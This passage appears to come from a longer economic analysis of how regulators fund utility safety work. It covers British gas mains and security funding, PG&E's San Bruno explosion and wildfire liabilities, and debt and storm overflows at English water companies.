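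Suppose a new rule requires a distributor to protect 50 substations from intruders, at an expected cost of £200,000 each. The regulator could pay for this in five ways:

- Automatic pass-through adds whatever the company spends to customers' bills.
- A surcharge with a later true-up collects the expected £10m through a separate charge. The regulator then corrects the total to match the actual cost, if it finds that cost reasonable. (California's special accounts for wildfire costs also rely on a later review.)
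- A reopener lets the company apply for a larger allowance. Here the regulator grants £10m, and the company and its customers split any difference from actual spending equally.
- Payment per unit gives the company £200,000 for each substation that an inspector confirms is secure.
- A "use it or lose it" allowance covers spending of up to £10m, and the company returns whatever it does not spend.

The last three columns of the table show the company's gain or loss if the work costs more than expected, if it costs less, and if the company protects only 40 substations:

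| Way of paying | Who bears an overspend | Who keeps an underspend | All 50 sites for £12m | All 50 sites for £8m | Only 40 sites for £8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass-through | Customers | Customers | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Surcharge with true-up | Customers, if the regulator approves | Customers | £0, or up to −£2m if it refuses | £0 | £0 |
| Reopener | Shared equally | Shared equally | −£1m | +£1m | +£1m |
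| Payment per unit | Company | Company | −£2m | +£2m | £0 |
| Use it or lose it | Company | Customers | −£2m | £0 | £0 |

Of these methods, only payment per unit rewards the company for doing the job more cheaply without also rewarding it for leaving work unfinished. Under the reopener, the company gains £1m whether it finds a cheaper method or leaves work undone, unless the regulator also takes back money for missing work. But payment per unit depends on the regulator setting a sensible price. At £240,000 a site, customers would pay £2m more than the work was expected to cost. The inspector also has to check that cheaper fences are good enough.

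Under the "use it or lose it" allowance, a company whose costs reach £240,000 a site uses up the allowance after 41 sites. It then has a financial reason to stop, so the regulator still needs to enforce the duty. The zeros in the first two rows leave out any profit from an allowed return above the cost of capital.

Reopeners can be slow. Under the price control that ran from 2021 to 2026, gas companies could apply for more money to deal with "stubs", short pieces of old iron pipe attached to larger mains. SGN applied in October 2023 and Cadent in March 2024. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Tier 1 Stubs Repex Policy Re-opener Final Determinations 2025* (2025) came more than a year after SGN's application. Until such a decision arrives, a company must either leave the hazard in place or start work and risk not getting its money back.

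### Replacing Britain's iron gas mains

Old iron gas mains corrode and crack, and the escaping gas can collect in buildings and explode. In 2002, Britain began a 30-year programme to remove the iron mains near buildings. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, supervises the work, while Ofgem decides how much customers pay for it.

Under HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031*, companies must take every iron main of up to eight inches in diameter within 30 metres of a building out of use by the end of 2032. They have to do the same for larger pipes only if the pipes' condition or risk justifies it. Companies have a strong legal reason to comply. They have an absolute duty to keep their pipelines in good repair, but following an HSE-approved programme gives them a defence if an iron pipe in that programme fails.

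The duty was foreseen, so it would fail Alberta's fifth test. HSE can approve programmes up to March 2031, when the current gas price control also ends, so Ofgem can plan for most of the work in advance. Ofgem still keeps the money separate. Its *RIIO 3 Final Determinations GD* (2025) has separate deliverables for small mains, the service pipes that connect them to buildings, and stubs. According to Cadent's *RIIO 3 draft determination response gas distribution annex*, Ofgem's draft decision kept a 3% cap on upward adjustments to the allowance for mains and a 10% cap for service pipes. Such caps limit what customers pay if the work grows.

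HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* (2024) reports that the length of small iron mains, excluding those of Wales & West Utilities, fell from 52,559 km in March 2014 to 27,056 km in March 2023, or by about 2,800 km a year. Removing the rest by the end of 2032 would require about the same pace, or slightly less because the figures include some pipes that are not near buildings.

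Fractures and corrosion failures on small mains also fell, but by less than the length of pipe did, so failures per remaining kilometre rose slightly. If companies had removed the worst pipes first, this rate would probably have fallen. HSE's researchers suggest that the companies may have chosen the wrong pipes, or that the remaining ones are deteriorating faster than the programme can remove them. The companies' risk model seems to work for individual pipes, since those with higher scores had more gas escapes into buildings. The review does not estimate how many explosions the programme has prevented.

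Wales & West Utilities' *Mandatory programme incl stubs EJP* sets out the case for replacing 2,043 km of mains and service pipes between 2026 and 2031, but the cost is redacted in the published version. The American evidence gives a better idea of what such work costs and achieves.

### Surcharges for American gas mains

American gas companies have complained that they must wait for a full price review before they can recover the cost of new mains. Some states now let them add a surcharge to bills in the meantime. *Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities* (Hausman and Muehlenbachs, 2019) estimated that replacing a mile of cast iron or unprotected steel main cost about $1.2m, but the estimate is imprecise, and figures reported to state regulators range from $170,000 to $3m. Nationally, the length of main built before 1940 had fallen by almost 20% since 2004.

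Companies with a surcharge spent 17% more in total. Their capital spending was about 26% higher, while spending on operations and maintenance hardly changed, as one would expect from a charge that pays only for new pipes. But Hausman and Muehlenbachs warn that states may have granted surcharges to companies that were already replacing their mains, so the surcharge may not have caused the whole increase.

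They also compared the cost of replacement with its benefits. In their preferred calculation, a mile of new main prevents 470,000 cubic feet of leaks a year for 40 years, so replacement costs $103 per thousand cubic feet of gas saved. Other assumptions give costs from $48 to $211. Each thousand cubic feet saved is worth about $5 in gas, about $27 in avoided climate damage and at most $2.74 in avoided explosions, so the benefits cover about a third of the $103 cost.

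Replacing old gas mains has a small safety benefit, partly because most accidents have other causes, such as people digging through a pipe. Gas distribution accidents kill an average of 11 Americans a year and injure 50, but corrosion, equipment failure and similar problems cause only about a fifth of incidents. Hausman and Muehlenbachs put the safety value of replacing a mile of old main at no more than about $600 a year, beyond the benefit of reducing leaks in general. That is worth about $14,000 over 40 years at a 3% discount rate, or roughly 1% of the replacement cost.

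They are right to treat this figure cautiously, because a single disaster could change it and the data leave out a 1996 explosion in Puerto Rico that killed 33 people. Replacement is also much easier to justify where old pipes leak badly under crowded streets. The average is therefore a good reason to replace those pipes first, rather than to leave them in place.

### When customers pay for the leaks

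Companies can also reduce leaks by finding and repairing them, which is often far cheaper than laying a new main. To learn what companies were willing to spend, Hausman and Muehlenbachs used federal safety rules that took effect in 2010. The rules required every company to assess and reduce its risks, so companies that already had bad leaks faced the most pressure. Those companies then cut their leaks more than others did.

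Operating and maintenance spending rose by about $0.48 for each thousand cubic feet of gas saved. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but even its upper end, about $2.30, is well below the $5.67 that companies were paying for the same amount of gas. So before the rules changed, companies had been neglecting repairs that cost less than the gas they would have saved, even without counting any benefit to safety or the climate.

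This is probably because almost every state lets companies charge customers for lost gas. Suppose a company buys 100 million cubic feet of gas at $5.67 per thousand and loses 2% of it. The lost gas costs $11,340, which the company recovers by adding about 12 cents to the price of each thousand cubic feet it sells. It can usually recover the cost of repairs too, but may have to wait for a price review, whereas the charge for gas adjusts automatically. Repairs also take up managers' time, which the company isn't paid for. In a 2013 survey, 19 of 41 state regulators said, in these or similar words, that they gave companies no incentive to manage lost gas.

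The companies passed through the cost of leaked gas, which removed much of their reason to repair the leaks. Paying for repairs would have had the opposite effect, so this result does not show that regulators should refuse to pass through the cost of safety work. A regulator that wants fewer leaks should make it easier for companies to recover the cost of repairs than the cost of lost gas.

Hausman and Muehlenbachs suggest paying each company for lost gas at the national average rate, much as yardstick competition would. If the average is 2%, the company in the example would gain $5,670 by cutting its losses to 1% and lose the same amount if they rose to 3%. But companies calculate lost gas by subtracting what they sell from what they buy, and about 30% of the figures for all companies are negative, though leaks can't be. Until companies measure leaks better, the rule would reward and punish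 them partly for meter errors.

### Security at British energy networks

Cyber and physical security are harder to fund than gas mains because the threat can change within months. Since 2018, Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations have required major energy networks to manage the risk of cyberattacks, with fines of up to £17m. The government also decides which physical sites need extra protection.

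Ofgem combines several of the methods in the table. In the transmission and gas price controls that began in 2021, it attached deliverables to security work and allowed reopeners if the requirements changed. It also applied a "use it or lose it" rule to money for protecting the computers that operate network equipment. For 2026 to 2031, Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Final Determinations Cadent* (2025) includes a separate deliverable for "Mandated Category 3 Security", which keeps Cadent's required site protection out of its general budget.

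The fine alone might not be enough. Suppose a company can save £10m by postponing a cyber upgrade, and there is a 10% chance that it will have to pay the full £17m. The expected fine is £1.7m. If the company keeps half of any underspend, it expects to gain £3.3m by waiting. If it has to return the whole £10m, it expects to lose £1.7m.

However, "use it or lose it" encourages a company to spend the money whether or not it makes the network safer. Outsiders can do little to check, because Ofgem keeps the details of companies' cyber plans confidential to avoid helping attackers. This makes it hard to tell whether customers are paying a fair price. A lack of successful attacks would not show that they are, since serious attacks are rare.

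### Waste or neglect

Critics of pass-through argue that a company has no reason to cut costs it can recover in full, and that it will prefer capital work. The American surcharges fit the second claim, since they were associated with more spending on pipes but not on maintenance. Hausman and Muehlenbachs point out, though, that companies and regulators may have believed that new mains were safer. The leak study supports the first claim, but only for the cost of lost gas. There is also some evidence that companies time their spending, which was about 7% higher in the years regulators used to set new prices. Companies may have been padding their costs, or they may have asked for a review because they expected costs to rise.

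The argument for separate funding is that regulators should be least willing to reward underspending on safety, because they may not be able to tell a saving from an omission until something fails. At the North Hyde substation, nearly seven years passed between the warning and the fire. Britain's gas mains offer some support for separate funding with a fixed amount of work. The length of small mains, which had a target, fell by 49% in nine years, while that of medium-sized mains, which did not, fell by only 9%. This suggests that companies carry out work that a regulator requires, counts and funds, but it is not a fair test of the funding, because HSE considers the larger pipes less dangerous and did not require companies to remove them all.

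A regulator can also fund work separately without paying whatever it costs. Ofgem applies its yearly efficiency cut to gas mains replacement too. For the price control that began in 2021, the CMA's *ELMA Final Determination Order* lowered the cut from 1.15% to 0.95% after companies appealed. On £100m of work, a 0.95% cut reduces funding by £950,000 in the first year.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to automatic pass-through and much less to payment per unit, where the company bears any overspend. For work that an inspector can count, such as kilometres of pipe or secure substations, a fixed price per unit is usually the better choice, provided the company starts with the riskiest units. Cyber security work can rarely be divided into such units, so customers are probably better off accepting some waste than letting a company profit from leaving its control systems unprotected.

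## Guarding against rare disasters: Pacific Gas and Electric

Separate funding pays for safety work, but a company also needs a reason to do that work well. A regulator can pay the company for each minute of lost power it avoids from everyday faults. The main incentive to prevent a rare disaster is the threat of fines and damages, which is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has.

### When the damage is larger than the company

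Suppose a network has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs £30bn. A safety programme would cut the chance to 0.5%. The company can lose at most £10bn before it is bankrupt:

**society's gain = 0.5% × £30bn = £150m a year**

**company's gain = 0.5% × £10bn = £50m a year**

If the programme costs £100m a year, society should want it, but shareholders do better without it. The economist Steven Shavell named this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Doubling the fine would not change the shareholders' incentive, because the company already could not pay it. If the company can pass some of the damages on to customers, its gain from the programme may be smaller still.

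The regulator can learn little from the company's disaster record about whether it is running such a programme. The company has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster if the yearly risk is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 0.5%. In either case, a manager who stays for five years will probably leave before a disaster happens.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to most of northern and central California. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, sets most of its prices based on its cost of service. Between 2010 and 2018, PG&E's equipment caused a fatal gas explosion and the deadliest wildfire in the state's history.

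### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline 30 inches across burst under a street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, traces the rupture to a bad weld in pipe that PG&E installed in 1956, when the flaw was already visible. The flaw grew, and the pipe burst when poorly planned electrical work at a gas terminal let the pressure rise. According to KQED's *Read NTSB Summary of San Bruno Investigation and Its 28 Findings*, the pressure was within PG&E's limit and would not have endangered a properly built pipe.

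Relying on a database that wrongly listed the pipe as seamless, PG&E first told investigators that it had no seam, although it had visibly split along one (CPUC, 2012). Consultants had warned PG&E in 1984 and 1986 that missing data weakened its assessment of pipeline risks, according to CPUC (2015), a proposed decision on penalties. After the explosion, PG&E listed more than 23,700 pipe segments in heavily populated areas for which it had not found a valid strength test.

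A pressure test would probably have revealed the defect in the weld, but state and federal rules exempted old pipelines from testing. The NTSB blamed both exemptions and the CPUC's failure to notice that PG&E's inspection programme was inadequate. PG&E then took 95 minutes to shut off the gas. Automatic or remote-controlled valves would have shortened that time.

Saving money may also have played a part. KQED cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* report on a 2008 company memo. According to the memo, PG&E knew that several welds on the line might be at risk, and it deliberately raised the pressure to avoid the possibility of costly inspections.

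### What PG&E was allowed, spent and earned

The CPUC's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to compare the gas transmission and storage business's spending with the amounts built into its prices. Harpster (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*, gave Overland's revised figures and answered PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin:

| | Allowed | Actual | Difference, by Overland | Difference, by PG&E's expert |
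|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating spending, 1997–2010 | $1,021m | $981m | −$40m | +$19m |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $1,733m | $1,616m | −$117m | +$262m |
| Revenue, 1999–2010 | $5,286m | $5,530m | +$244m | +$516m |

The allowed and actual amounts come from Overland. Brattle, the consultancy that prepared PG&E's evidence, also found in its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that spending had equalled or exceeded the allowance.

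The two sides could disagree this much because the first settlement between PG&E and its customers listed prices for each service but no overall budget. Both experts had to infer from the prices how much spending they were meant to cover, and they reached very different capital allowances for 2008 to 2010. O'Loughlin's operating figure also includes $22m that PG&E spent responding to the explosion, without which the $19m overspend he found becomes a $3m underspend.

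They agreed that the business was very profitable. Overland calculated that it returned an average of 14.3% on shareholders' capital from 1999 to 2010, when the CPUC had allowed between 10.6% and 11.4%, and that it collected $435m more than it needed to earn the allowed return, or about $36m a year. O'Loughlin put the surplus at $479.5m and attributed much of it to gas storage. The original audit, as quoted in a filing by the regulator's consumer advocates (CPUC, 2012), criticised PG&E for not using the surplus to improve safety.

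### A price cap's motive without a price cap

Regulatory lag let PG&E keep the surplus, because the settlement had fixed its prices several years ahead. In Overland's reconstruction, revenue for most of the system rose by 2.5% a year until 2002, whatever PG&E spent. Although PG&E was nominally under cost-of-service regulation, it had the same motive as a price-capped company to put off spending until after the next review.

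The timing of PG&E's capital spending fits that motive. From 1998 to 2000, the company spent $88m less than Overland thinks its prices allowed. In 2001 and 2002, the last two years of the settlement, it spent $80m more than they allowed. O'Loughlin calculates the allowances differently and finds that PG&E underspent by $139m in the first period and overspent by $65m in the second. British distributors also made their greatest savings early in each price control. But one company's spending over five years is weak evidence, and the totals include projects that had nothing to do with safety.

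PG&E's rate base was also $62m smaller, on average, than the one built into its prices. The Averch-Johnson effect would have tended to make it larger.

None of this proves that underspending caused the explosion. The operating shortfall averaged less than $3m a year, and the bad weld was more than 40 years old when the study period began. But the CPUC's proposed decision concludes that PG&E deferred some necessary safety investment even though customers were paying for it. Extra funding alone would not have prevented the deferrals. The CPUC later required its staff to report on how PG&E had spent the safety money from its 2014 price review.

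### The fine and the conviction

The penalty shows how a company's wealth limits punishment. The proposed decision counted 2,425 violations, some lasting nearly 60 years, for a total of 18.4 million days. At the legal minimum of $500 a day, the fine would have been about $9.2 billion. Consumer advocates argued that a fine proportional to the harm would probably exceed PG&E's market value. The CPUC's staff asked for $2.25 billion, partly because their consultants thought PG&E could raise that much without harming customers.

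In April 2015, the commissioners voted 4–0 for $1.6 billion, as Knickmeyer (2015), in *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*, reported. Shareholders had to pay for all of it:

- $850m for future safety work on gas pipelines
- $400m in refunds to customers
- $300m as a fine to the state
- about $50m for other safety measures

The safety work would normally have enlarged the rate base and earned a profit. According to PG&E (2017), the CPUC offset the capital part of the penalty against the rate base, so shareholders earned nothing on it and the required investment was a real penalty. Even so, the CPUC's president, Michael Picker, said that PG&E was so large that fines had little effect on it. The company had earned $1.6 billion in 2014.

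The criminal courts had much less power to punish PG&E. In August 2016, a jury convicted the company of five pipeline safety crimes and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The maximum fine was $500,000 per count, or $3m in total, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*. Prosecutors had originally sought $562m, KQED reports, but the court had dismissed the allegations that would have allowed a larger fine. The judge also imposed five years of probation, an outside monitor and 10,000 hours of community service, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. The monitor's power to inspect the company's records may have mattered more than the fine.

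### The Camp Fire

PG&E was still on probation on 8 November 2018, when an iron hook broke on one of its transmission towers in the Sierra Nevada foothills. The hook had held up a live wire for nearly a century and had gradually worn through. The loose wire struck the tower, and molten metal set fire to the brush below. The Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 19,000 buildings, including most of the town of Paradise.

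Local prosecutors found that PG&E had made its inspections less frequent and less thorough. The company relied mainly on air and ground patrols, which could not reveal the wear on a small hook high on the tower. PG&E had no record of anyone climbing the tower to inspect it since at least 2001. After the fire, crews climbed other towers on the line and found more worn hooks, and PG&E closed the line permanently.

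In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was about $3.5m, again the legal maximum.

The civil claims were a far greater threat. California courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns even if the utility was not negligent. PG&E faced about $30 billion in claims from the fires of 2017 and 2018, while its shares had been worth about $25 billion the day before the Camp Fire. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

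The bankruptcy plan gave a trust for individual victims $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. The trust has paid about 70% of the value of the claims it approved, so victims bore part of the loss. The old shareholders kept a stake in the company. PG&E continued operating throughout because nobody else could have supplied its customers.

### Wildfire plans and cost accounts

California responded mainly by supervising utilities' fire prevention more closely and adding insurance to cover losses when fires occur. Each large private utility must submit a wildfire plan covering its inspections, tree-cutting and equipment upgrades. A separate state office now reviews these plans and commissions audits of the spending, such as Crowe's *PG&E WMP Expenditures Performance Audit* (2021).

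Utilities record much of the cost in special accounts outside their ordinary budgets. They later ask the CPUC to let them collect the money from customers, and the CPUC may refuse any spending it finds unreasonable. Between 2019 and 2023, it authorised the three largest private utilities to collect about $27 billion for wildfire prevention and insurance. Their yearly spending on reducing wildfire risk has since reached about $9 billion, almost double the 2020 figure, according to *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025).

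These accounts remove the motive behind PG&E's underspending on gas, but like other forms of pass-through, they give a utility little reason to find cheaper ways to do the work. Reviewers have to judge the spending years later, after the trees have been cut and the crews paid.

### The wildfire fund

In July 2019, California created a fund of about $21 billion to pay claims from fires that utilities cause. Customers provide half through a charge on their bills, and shareholders of the three companies provide the other half. A utility and its insurers cover roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year, and the fund pays the rest.

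If the CPUC later finds that the utility acted unreasonably, the utility must repay the fund, up to 20% of the shareholders' part of its electricity network's rate base over three years. This limit applies only if the utility holds a safety certificate and did not consciously disregard safety. The certificate requires an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on the board and executive pay that depends partly on safety. The CPUC also presumes that a utility with a certificate acted reasonably, unless critics raise serious doubt.

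In the example at the start of this section, suppose the shareholders' part of the rate base is £10bn. The limit then reduces the most the company can lose from £10bn to £2bn, not counting its insurance and its contributions to the fund. Halving the chance of a disaster is now worth only £10m a year to shareholders, compared with £150m to society.

The fund is still defensible. Victims can collect from it without waiting for a bankruptcy court, and a solvent utility can borrow more cheaply, which keeps customers' bills down. But because the fund weakens the financial threat, safety depends more on the plans, certificates and inspections. San Bruno shows the risk of relying on these, since PG&E had an inspection programme then too, and the regulator did not notice it was failing.

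Claims from the Eaton Fire of January 2025 could use up the fund's entire $21 billion. The fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles, and a federal lawsuit filed that September blamed Southern California Edison's equipment. The state had renewed Edison's safety certificate less than a month before the fire.

In September 2025, another law, SB 254, added as much as $18 billion, again half from customers and half from shareholders, and extended the customers' charge to 2045. It also barred the three utilities from earning a return for shareholders on $6 billion of wildfire investment, as the 2019 law had done for $5 billion. The state's earthquake insurer had until April 2026 to report on other ways of sharing the losses.

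In December 2025, the CPUC cut PG&E's allowed return on shareholders' capital for 2026 from 10.28% to 9.98%. PG&E had asked for 11.3%, arguing partly that investors wanted a higher return for bearing wildfire risk.

Other states are making similar choices. At least 19 have utilities with wildfire plans, according to RMI, an energy research group. Utah lets utilities build a fund from customers' bills and caps damages at $450,000 per person, except in cases of wrongful death. The cap protects the utility by leaving more of the loss with the people whose homes burn. PNNL (2026), a report from a US government laboratory, also lists higher insurance and borrowing costs and government backstop funds among the costs of wildfire.

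### Burying lines or cutting the power faster

PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, which could cost customers up to $60 billion. Cheaper measures can also prevent fires. Insulated wires are less likely to spark when a branch touches them. "Fast-trip" settings make existing protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so it shuts off a line almost as soon as something touches it. PG&E tried these settings in 2021 and extended them to all its high-risk areas in 2022.

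Warner and colleagues compared days of similar fire risk before and after the change. They estimate that the settings cut the chance of a tree or branch starting a fire by 82%, with a range of 67% to 90%. Extra tree-cutting reduced ignitions by 48%, with a very wide range of 3% to 73%. Without any of PG&E's measures, ignitions from vegetation would have been 4.5 times as high in 2022 and 2023. The settings accounted for about 80% of the reduction.

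The paper gives costs per building saved because most ignitions do little damage, and only 4.5% grew into fires of more than 10 acres. Its figures still allow a rough estimate of the cost per ignition. PG&E has 767 circuits with 25,000 miles of overhead line in high-risk areas, and each circuit starts about one fire every three years. That is about one ignition a year for every 100 miles, so a mile of line would cause 0.4 ignitions over 40 years.

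PG&E expected burying to cost $2.8m a mile by 2026. Buried routes are about 25% longer, so replacing a mile of overhead line costs $3.5m. Warner and colleagues left out insulated wires because PG&E had installed too few to measure their effect. The table assumes that they cost $0.8m a mile and prevent 65% of ignitions, which is close to the utilities' own estimates:

| Measure | Share of ignitions prevented | Cost per ignition avoided, without fast-trip | Cost per ignition avoided, with fast-trip already on |
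|---|---|---|---|
| Burying lines | About 100% | $9m | $49m |
| Insulated wires | About 65% | $3m | $17m |
| Fast-trip settings | About 82% | Much lower, mostly the cost of power cuts | Not applicable |

The figures in the last column are too high, because fast-trip settings operate only on dangerous days and burying lines also reduces tree-cutting costs. After allowing for such savings, Warner and colleagues find that burying lines is about a quarter as cost-effective once fast-trip settings are in use. They estimate that fast-trip settings, combined with deliberate shutoffs in extreme weather, could reduce risk as much as PG&E's plan to bury lines while saving about $30 billion.

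The comparison also leaves out deaths and smoke, and customers may object to more power cuts. Fast-trip settings leave about 18% of the risk, while burying a line removes almost all of it. Where residents have only one narrow road out, the extra protection could justify the cost of burying the line.

### Is PG&E's choice a sign of capital bias?

PG&E has a financial reason to prefer burying power lines. At $2.8 million a mile, burying 10,000 miles would add $28 billion to the rate base, and shareholders provide 52% of PG&E's capital. For every percentage point by which the allowed return exceeds the return they require, shareholders would gain about $146 million a year at first. Warner and colleagues find that lowering the overall cost of capital from 7.5% to 5% would cut the cost of burying lines by nearly 20%.

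However, PG&E announced its plan to bury power lines in July 2021, before it could have known how well the fast-trip settings would work. Warner and colleagues also found burying lines more cost-effective than extra tree-cutting, because trees grow back. A company with no capital bias could have made the same choice at the time, particularly after a bankruptcy caused by fires. PG&E has kept its 10,000-mile goal since the results came in, which is better evidence of bias than the original plan.

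In November 2023, the CPUC scaled back PG&E's request to bury about 2,000 miles of power lines. It approved burying 1,230 miles and installing insulated wires on another 778 miles through 2026. That decision fits the cost figures better than PG&E's request did, though it still funds a good deal of burying.

### Climate, inspection, management or regulation?

Climate change explains part of the wildfire damage. Hotter, drier conditions let fires spread further, and most climate models project at least 50% more burned area in the western United States by mid-century. But climate change did not cause the wear on the hook or the San Bruno explosion. San Diego Gas & Electric, which the CPUC regulates in much the same way, spent heavily on prevention after its equipment caused major fires in 2007, and it has not caused a comparable fire since. Its territory is much smaller and has fewer trees,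 so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Poor management is a better-supported explanation. The NTSB listed similar failures in PG&E gas accidents in 1981 and 2008, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2011) called San Bruno an "organizational accident". In its second audit, which covered local gas pipes, Overland blamed ineffective executives and could not establish exactly how PG&E had spent the money, according to Claims Journal (2013). PG&E disputed some of those findings. The NTSB also found that ineffective enforcement by the regulator, the CPUC, had let PG&E's failures continue for many years.

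The form of regulation matters most in the gas case, where PG&E's revenue was fixed and it gained by delaying work. It explains much less about the Camp Fire. A federal regulator sets the revenue for PG&E's transmission lines. Before the fire, PG&E asked for new rates almost every year, so it could not keep savings on inspections for long. Power lines have also started deadly fires under multi-year price controls, in Victoria, Australia, in 2009 and in Hawaii in 2023.

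## Watching the owners' finances: water companies in England

The most PG&E's owners could lose was far less than the damage its equipment could cause. Owners can put even less of their own money at risk by having the company borrow. The English water companies had almost no debt when the government sold them in 1989. By late 2026 the largest, Thames Water, owed nearly £20bn and depended on emergency loans.

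### Privatisation

Until 1989, ten public authorities ran the sewers and supplied most of the water in England and Wales. The Treasury limited their borrowing, and European law was about to require cleaner beaches and drinking water. Margaret Thatcher's government sold them on the stock market for about £7.6bn, after writing off roughly £5bn of their debts and giving them about £1.5bn in cash.

The new companies needed to invest, so their price cap let prices rise faster than inflation, by RPI + K, whereas British Telecom's cap kept price rises below inflation. K averaged about 5% a year at first. Ofwat now resets the limits every five years.

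The government kept special shares that let it block takeovers until the end of 1994. After that, foreign utilities and later investment funds bought most of the companies, and many of the new owners borrowed heavily.

### What borrowing does to the owners' return

Ofwat sets the allowed return at what an efficient company with a standard mix of debt and shareholders' money would need, regardless of how much each company actually owes. In the 2024 review, the assumed mix was 55% debt. Owners therefore bear the loss if their company borrows badly, but keep the savings if they replace their own money with cheaper debt.

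Let a be the allowed return on the whole rate base, i the interest rate on the company's debt and g its gearing, which is debt as a share of the rate base. Ignoring tax:

**return on owners' money = a + (a − i) × g/(1 − g)**

Suppose the rate base is £1,000m and the allowed return is 6%, or £60m a year:

| | 40% debt | 80% debt |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money in the company | £600m | £200m |
| Owners' return if debt costs 4% | 7.3% | 14% |
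| Owners' return if debt costs 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Owners' return if debt costs 8% | 4.7% | −2% |

When debt costs 4%, the owners nearly double their return by borrowing more, and they can also take out £400m without selling any assets. But at the higher debt level, each one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate lowers their return by four points, compared with two-thirds of a point at 40% debt.

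In practice the loss builds slowly, because water companies borrow for decades at fixed rates and Ofwat updates its assumptions at each review. Many also have debt that grows with inflation. Their rate base grows with inflation too, but the companies take years to turn that growth into cash.

Whether the owners gain from high debt is disputed. In standard finance theory, the 14% only compensates them for a riskier investment, and lenders should charge a heavily indebted company more. In 2019, Ofwat ordered heavily indebted companies to share the benefit with customers. The CMA dropped the rule when it decided four companies' appeals in 2021, partly because it doubted that there was a benefit to share. Owners could still gain because interest reduces a company's tax bill, and lenders may charge too little for the risk if they expect the government to rescue an essential company.

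Debt also weakens the incentive to prevent disasters. Suppose a pollution disaster would cost the company £500m, and better maintenance would cut the yearly chance of one by a percentage point. The maintenance is worth £5m a year to owners with £600m at stake, but only £2m a year to owners with £200m at stake, because they can't lose more than that. If it costs £3m a year, only the first group will pay for it.

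### The record since 1989

Companies invested about twice as much each year after privatisation as the public authorities had in the 1980s, and the total has reached roughly £200bn in today's money. Average household bills rose about 40% more than inflation between 1989 and 2015.

Some results are good. More than 99.9% of drinking-water tests meet the legal standards, and *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, describes drinking water as one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well. In the early 1990s, 28% of English bathing waters met the highest standard then in force, and by 2024, 64% were rated "excellent" under a stricter one.

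Leakage took longer to improve, peaking at about 5 billion litres a day in 1994/95, five years after privatisation. Ofwat set compulsory targets after the 1995 drought, and leakage has since fallen to about 3 billion litres a day, still around a fifth of the water that companies supply. The timing suggests that the targets reduced leakage more than private ownership did, though leaks also became easier to find.

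Rivers are in much worse condition. Only 16.1% of England's water bodies had good ecological status at the last full count in 2019, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), which the British and Welsh governments ordered. Water companies are responsible for only part of this, because farms and roads also pollute rivers.

### Did dividends replace investment?

By 2023, the water companies of England and Wales owed more than £60bn, or almost 70% of their combined rate base. Critics argue that this money went to shareholders. In the petition *Hold a referendum to bring the water industry into public ownership*, which has more than 190,000 signatures, Smith writes that shareholders have received over £85bn in total, but does not explain the figure.

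David Hall and Karol Yearwood of the University of Greenwich found in 2020 that from 1991 to 2019 the English companies invested £123bn, paid £57bn in dividends and took on £48bn of debt. If shareholders put in little new money, customers' payments left about £132bn after running costs, interest and tax (123 + 57 − 48). That would have covered all of the investment and £9bn of the dividends, and the companies would have borrowed to pay the other £48bn.

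The companies reply that they invested more than twice what they paid out in dividends, and that nobody would have bought shares that paid none. Some dividends also went to parent companies, which used them to pay interest on their own debts.

Both sides' figures can be right, because neither set measures what the companies would have built if they had paid smaller dividends. Ofwat decides how much investment customers will fund. In the example above, the owners who take out £400m do not change the pipes, and the extra interest comes out of their own return. So a dividend need not reduce investment in the year the company pays it. The harm comes later, when costs rise and the company has neither spare cash nor owners willing to invest more.

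Thames Water followed that course. A group led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it from 2006 to 2017. In that time, Thames's debt rose from about £3.4bn to £10.8bn and it paid about £2.7bn in dividends. Macquarie points out that Thames invested around £11bn over the same period. The next owners took no dividends for themselves, but in March 2024 they refused to put in £500m they had promised, because they considered Ofwat's terms too harsh. The parent company defaulted on its debt soon afterwards.

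### Storm overflows

In much of England, the same pipes carry sewage and rainwater. When heavy rain fills them, storm overflows release the mixture into rivers or the sea so it does not back up into streets and homes. England has more than 14,000 of these overflows. Companies may use them in exceptional conditions, but a spill is illegal if the company has broken its permit, for example by treating less sewage than the permit requires before releasing the rest.

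For most of the period since privatisation, nobody knew how often they spilled. Permits seldom required a monitor, and a company that fitted one voluntarily would have been collecting evidence against itself. About 7% of overflows had monitors in 2010. A minister asked companies in 2013 to cover the great majority by 2020, and they finished the job at the end of 2023. The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law in England, publishes the results:

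| Year | Spills | Hours | Average spills per monitored overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 403,171 | 3.1m | 33 |
| 2022 | 301,091 | 1.8m | 23 |
| 2023 | 464,056 | 3.6m | 33 |
| 2024 | 450,398 | 3.6m | 32 |

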